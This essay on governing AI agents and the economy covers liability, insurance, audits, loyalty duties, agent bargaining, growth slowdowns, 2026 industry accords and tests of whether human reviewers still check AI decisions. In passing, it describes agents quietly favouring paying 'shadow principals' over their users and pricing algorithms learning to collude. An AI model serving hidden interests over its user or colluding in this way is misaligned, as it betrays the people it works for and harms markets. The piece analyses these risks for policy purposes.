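### Who answers for an AI agent

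A court can enforce a contract only if it knows who made it. Hadfield and Koh trace legal identity back to the Qin dynasty and Athens. The Qin imposed surnames as early as the 4th century BC to tax and conscript people, and in Athens only registered citizens could own land or go to court. Today, companies must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no such system, so a shopper whose agent pays a dishonest seller's agent may never learn who ran the seller's agent.

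One remedy is a register that links every agent that makes contracts to a person or firm, who is then liable for everything the agent does. The register would be cheap, but the liability would go further than the law usually does. Courts seldom hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and employers normally answer only for what employees do within their authority. That limit is hard to apply to an agent whose only instruction is to make a million dollars.

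The alternative is to treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court can seize. If an agent holds $10,000 and does $1 million of damage, its victims recover 1%, and an owner could exploit this by splitting a risky business among a hundred agents with few assets. The law would have to require agents to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting what AI systems may own, since property is a source of influence. A deposit that the agent can't spend or invest would satisfy both aims, though it would rule out most of the trade that Salib and Goldstein hope would keep peace between humans and AI.

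A limit on AI property would also not cover AI-run firms that belong to foundations. A law could address this by requiring every large company to show which living people can claim its profits or dismiss its directors. Many charities would have to reorganise, and some firms would move to countries without the rule.

### Making firms pay for what they don't check

Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear the harm their unchecked AI does to others. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year by not checking its AI's work, but that creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that costs other people $400 million. The expected harm is $400,000 a year, four times the saving, but a firm that never pays for it will skip the checks.

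Full liability wouldn't make the firm check the work if it is worth only $20 million. An accident would bankrupt it, so its expected payment is $20,000 a year. It would start checking if the law also made it insure the whole $400 million, because an insurer would charge at least $400,000 a year for unchecked work and much less for checked work. If the rule covered everyone who sells in a country, careless firms could not undercut careful ones there, but they still could abroad.

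Insurance works best when accidents are independent, but copies of one AI model tend to fail together. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which automated trading probably made worse. Share values fell by about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, more than any insurer could pay. Liability also requires a clear wrong. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high together without being told to, and some evidence suggests that this has happened at German petrol stations. A law that punishes only agreements between people would not cover this.

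Checking AI is also cheaper when firms share the work. Suppose it costs $500,000 to find a hidden fault in a popular model, and knowing about the fault is worth $2,000 to each of the 1,000 firms that use it. No single firm would pay for the check, although together the firms would gain $2 million. Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to treat the means of checking AI as a public good.

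Public inspectors could review a random sample of decisions instead of all of them. In the earlier example, 209 managers would have to work all day to review 10,000 decisions. One person could review a random sample of 400 in about eight days and estimate the proportion of bad decisions to within five percentage points. But if only one of the 10,000 decisions were disastrous, the sample would have just a 4% chance of including it.

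Secrecy also makes regulation harder. A regulator can test a finished car, but no public laboratory can afford to rebuild a leading AI model to see how it works. Inspectors would therefore need access to the company's data and training methods. Hadfield and Koh warn that even then, companies could manipulate what they share, as banks tend to do in stress tests.

### A duty of loyalty

An agent can stay within the law and still serve someone other than its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may also reflect. Suppose a shopper's agent finds two equally good kettles, one for $40 and one for $46, and the maker of the $46 kettle pays the agent's provider $5 per sale. A duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes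 a client, would require the provider to pick the cheaper kettle. A rule that only required the provider to disclose the payment would be weaker, since "Sponsored" labels did not significantly change what people chose in the e-book experiment.

A provider that used to earn $5 on each of 40 purchases a year would have to charge the shopper up to $200 a year instead. Many people would rather use a free agent, so a voluntary duty would probably cover only the few who pay for it.

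Disloyal agents also harm people other than their users. Agents' random mistakes cancel out in a large market, but Hadfield and Koh point out that when agents all favour the same sellers, prices stop reflecting what people want, and producers who follow those prices make the wrong things.

### Agents that bargain for individuals

Besides shopping for people, loyal AI agents could bargain for them. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately, to everyone's benefit. But the neighbours have to find each other, agree on a demand and enforce the deal, which usually takes more effort than the deal is worth. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could remove most of this effort. The agent of a parent whose child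 has asthma might charge diesel trucks a fee to use the family's street, and each truck's agent would pay or take another route. Writing for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes a similar future in which agents are people's "faithful representatives".

Bargaining still has to start from somebody's rights. Suppose 200 households live beside a data centre whose fans run all night, and quieter cooling would cost its owner $150,000 a year, or $750 per household. The average household would pay up to $500 a year for quiet, but if it already had a right to quiet, it would want $1,000 a year to accept the noise. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, partly because they can only pay what they have.

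| Who lives nearby | If the data centre has a right to make noise | If households have a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Average households (would pay $500, would accept $1,000) | Noise, and no payment | Quiet, at the owner's expense |
| Rich households (would pay $2,000, would accept $4,000) | Quiet, and each household pays $750 to $2,000 | Quiet, at the owner's expense |
| Poor households (would pay $50, would accept $300) | Noise, and no payment | Noise, and each household receives $300 to $750 |

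In this example, every agent is honest and bargaining costs nothing, but whether a household gets quiet at night still depends on its wealth. Rich households get quiet whether or not the law gives them a right to it. Average households get it only if they have that right, and poor households sell the right because they need the money.

Fast growth would quickly make quiet more expensive if the owner could cut the noise only by running fewer machines at night, because those machines would earn more each year. At 24% growth, the cost would pass $200,000 in less than a year and a half, and the owner could then afford to buy out the average households. If those households had a right to quiet, they would at least share in the gains.

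Krier accepts that the starting rights are a political choice, and would begin with existing law and let democracies change it. He also proposes public funding for basic agents, much as governments pay for public defenders. This would give poor people a skilled negotiator but no more money. He would let agents vote on equal terms, instead of bidding, on matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. That brings back the usual problems of politics, such as majorities ignoring a minority who care much more.

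A single household could also hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes a club in which each member privately states the least it would accept, and software combines the answers into one offer. Members who persistently name huge sums would pay a fee in proportion to their claim. The fee would deter bluffing, but a family with little cash that truly can't bear the noise would also have to pay it.

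Competition between agents could destroy some of the gains. Suppose a deal is worth $100 in total, and each side tells its agent to accept no less than $60 because a tougher agent usually gets more. The agents then can't reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh call this a race to the bottom, and *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediating how people design such agents, so that the results are fairer and more efficient.

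An agent must also represent its owner's preferences accurately. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on people's behalf. When enough qualities matter, a person would do better to meet two people herself than to let her clone search an unlimited number, even if the clone's errors are small. Agents should therefore be more useful for matters like noise and delivery fees than for choices that depend on many factors.

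*The Coasean Singularity?* stresses that results depend on how firms design AI agents and earn money from them, and on whether the agents work across platforms. An agent that belongs to one shopping site can hardly threaten to take its user elsewhere. Private bargains also cannot replace the state, as Krier says, because somebody has to enforce contracts and stop people from releasing a deadly virus, whatever they offer to pay. A government can also break its own promises, and no higher court can stop it.

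### Paying firms for results that people value

Bargaining agents act on what their owners want now, which may differ from what those owners would want on reflection. Edelman and colleagues propose market intermediaries that would negotiate for thousands of customers at once and pay suppliers according to how much they improved those customers' lives, judged by the customers' own values.

In the example of the teacher, her video app earns 30 cents from an evening she regrets and 5 cents from one she doesn't. If an intermediary paid the app 40 cents for each evening she was glad about the next day, the app would earn more by letting her stop early. These payments could cost up to $146 a year for an app that used to be free, and people without wages would need a dividend or a public subsidy to afford them.

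Measuring the result is harder than paying for it. The teacher may sleep better because the school term has ended. The app could also raise its score by nagging her for a good rating or by recruiting customers who are already content. An intermediary could give the new version to a random half of its customers and pay only for the difference between the two groups. The app would then not be paid for improvements caused by the holidays, but it could still influence the ratings.

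The intermediary also needs bargaining power. A company whose app has a hundred million users can ignore an intermediary that represents ten thousand, and if a single intermediary grew large enough to have that power, its own loyalty to its users would become the problem. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure results that resist manipulation and who should bear the risk when those results take years to appear.

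They also mention a higher tax rate on activity detached from human interests. In principle, this would apply to the steel and robot companies that trade only with each other. But an official would have to decide how much of a data centre serves patients and how much serves speculation, and its owner would have a strong incentive to sell a little computing to a hospital to reduce the tax.

### Steering research towards tools that need people

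Governments could instead influence which machines get built. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, argue for steering research towards inventions that raise the demand for labour, especially where it's hard to compensate workers in other ways.

For example, suppose a robot nurse would raise output by 10 but cut wages by 5, so that owners gain 15. A diagnostic tool that lets ordinary nurses do specialists' work would raise output by only 6, of which workers get 4 and owners 2. If the government can redistribute without waste, the robot is better, because owners could give workers 9, which would make workers as well off as the tool would, and still keep 6. If half of every dollar redistributed is lost, owners would have to give up 18 to do the same, which is more than the 15 they gain, so the tool is better.

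The case for steering eventually weakens as machines improve. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering first becomes more valuable as technology lowers the value of labour, but that beyond some point governments do better to redistribute. Trammell and Patel also doubt that steering can keep workers necessary for long. A country that refused the robot nurse would have to keep refusing it as it got cheaper and other countries bought it, and the research behind the diagnostic tool would probably help someone build the robot anyway. Steering may still be useful for some decades before full automation, while wages still support most families.

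In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also favour tools over agents that decide for people, and would use AI for the work people dislike. They compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. With 2023 estimates, the pattern weakens or reverses, because language models can do parts of the work of teachers and therapists. Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI won't necessarily lose them, but the comparison suggests that automation will not be concentrated in dull jobs unless someone directs it there.

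### The post-growth critique

O'Neill and colleagues object to growth itself as a goal. Their school of economics, post-growth, holds that rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim to provide enough for everyone within the planet's limits. They judge progress using the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, and its outer ring the most pressure the environment can take.

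Their most practical proposal is a cap on the energy or computing power that AI may use. If machines now use half of what the cap allows, and their energy use grows with output at 24% a year, they reach the cap in about three years. After that, output can grow only as fast as machines become more efficient, perhaps 5% a year. Without a cap, better efficiency often leads firms to expand and use at least as much energy as before.

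A cap would protect people from being outbid for energy if it left a share for households. It would also make the right to use energy scarce and valuable, like land, so governments could auction permits and pay out the revenue. But if one country capped its data centres, companies would build the next ones elsewhere. O'Neill and colleagues want countries to govern AI together as a commons, but this plan faces the same obstacles as a global tax on capital.

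Some of their other arguments are weaker. They fear that developing AI in a growth-oriented economy trains it to pursue growth at people's expense. But companies train their models to complete tasks, not to raise national GDP. The pressure to replace people comes from competition for customers, which would continue even if the economy stopped growing. Aiming for "enough" also doesn't make an AI system safe by itself, because a system that must guarantee everyone's needs could keep taking resources to be more certain of success.

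They also want to turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profit organisations. Such a laboratory would serve people better only if its members or the public could in practice dismiss its directors.

### What slower growth buys and what it costs

A government might accept growth but want it to be slower. At 24% a year, compounded continuously, 1,000-fold growth takes about 29 years, or seven US presidential elections. At 12%, it takes about 58 years, or fourteen elections. Patient savers would still become richer than others, but legislatures would have twice as many years to tax them.

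Slower growth would leave output at 11 times its starting level after 20 years instead of 122 times. It would also delay any medical advances from AI. About 60 million people die each year, so if those advances could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths.

A delay brings almost no benefit unless people use the time to build better institutions. Suppose people care about the next 50 years, expect those years to be equally good if all goes well, and would lose nearly everything they value if they permanently lost their influence. A one-year delay then takes away about 2% of the value they hope for, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of permanently losing influence by more than two percentage points. Someone who cares about later generations would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in that risk, while a person with a fatal illness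 might accept no delay at all.

A country that slows its growth alone also falls behind other countries. If two economies start equal and one grows at 12% while the other grows at 24%, the faster one is twice as large after about six years and has the military and political advantages that come with its size.

### What companies and governments have agreed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, within a nine-hour period, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*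 (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists obstacles to this, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump.

The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't slow AI development. Six companies signed the one-page accord on 29 September, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team verify the monitoring, and to let outside auditors test both the monitoring and the verification. An independent committee of each company's board would review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that a government task force is considering how existing liability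 laws could apply to AI companies.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. These are useful steps towards shared checking, but each company still sets its own standards and faces no penalty for missing a date.

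Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that only a law could make every company comply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that his suggestions include independent audits, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before each further step.

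Amodei's pause would matter most if AI research became very fast. A 90-day pause would lengthen the time between AI generations from six months to nine, or from one month to four. However fast the research went, no company could go through more than about four generations a year, or six with a 60-day pause. But the rule would delay full automation more than it would slow growth afterwards, because it would not limit how quickly robots build other robots.

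By early December none of this had become law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large firms can afford and their small rivals can't. The objection has some force, since a $5 million audit would take half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. A law could reduce the problem by applying only to the most powerful models, but small models that anyone can download and alter also carry risks.

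### Measuring whether people still decide

A rule that slows automation when people are losing influence requires a way to measure that influence. Kulveit and colleagues have asked for statistics on how much AI systems earn, spend and decide. Later measures mostly track other things. The accord's auditors will monitor whether models are safe, and O'Neill and colleagues' use of the Doughnut shows whether people have enough and whether the environment can sustain that. An economy could do well on both measures even if people had no power to change it.

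How often people approve an AI system's recommendations does not show whether they are checking them. If managers approve 998 of 1,000 recommendations, the system may be excellent or the managers may have stopped reading. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine. A firm could test its managers by mixing 50 deliberately bad recommendations with the real ones. If the managers rejected 45 of the bad ones, their approval would be some evidence that a recommendation was good, but if they rejected only five, the AI system would in effect be making the decisions.

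Auditors could run this test in every large firm and publish the results, and a law could require firms with poor scores to delegate less. Managers would read more carefully if they knew a test was coming, so auditors would have to run it without warning. The test would also cover only people whose job is to check AI. Testing whether voters can still change the economy's course is harder, because they may not try until they badly want to, and by then it could be too late to fix any problem this reveals.
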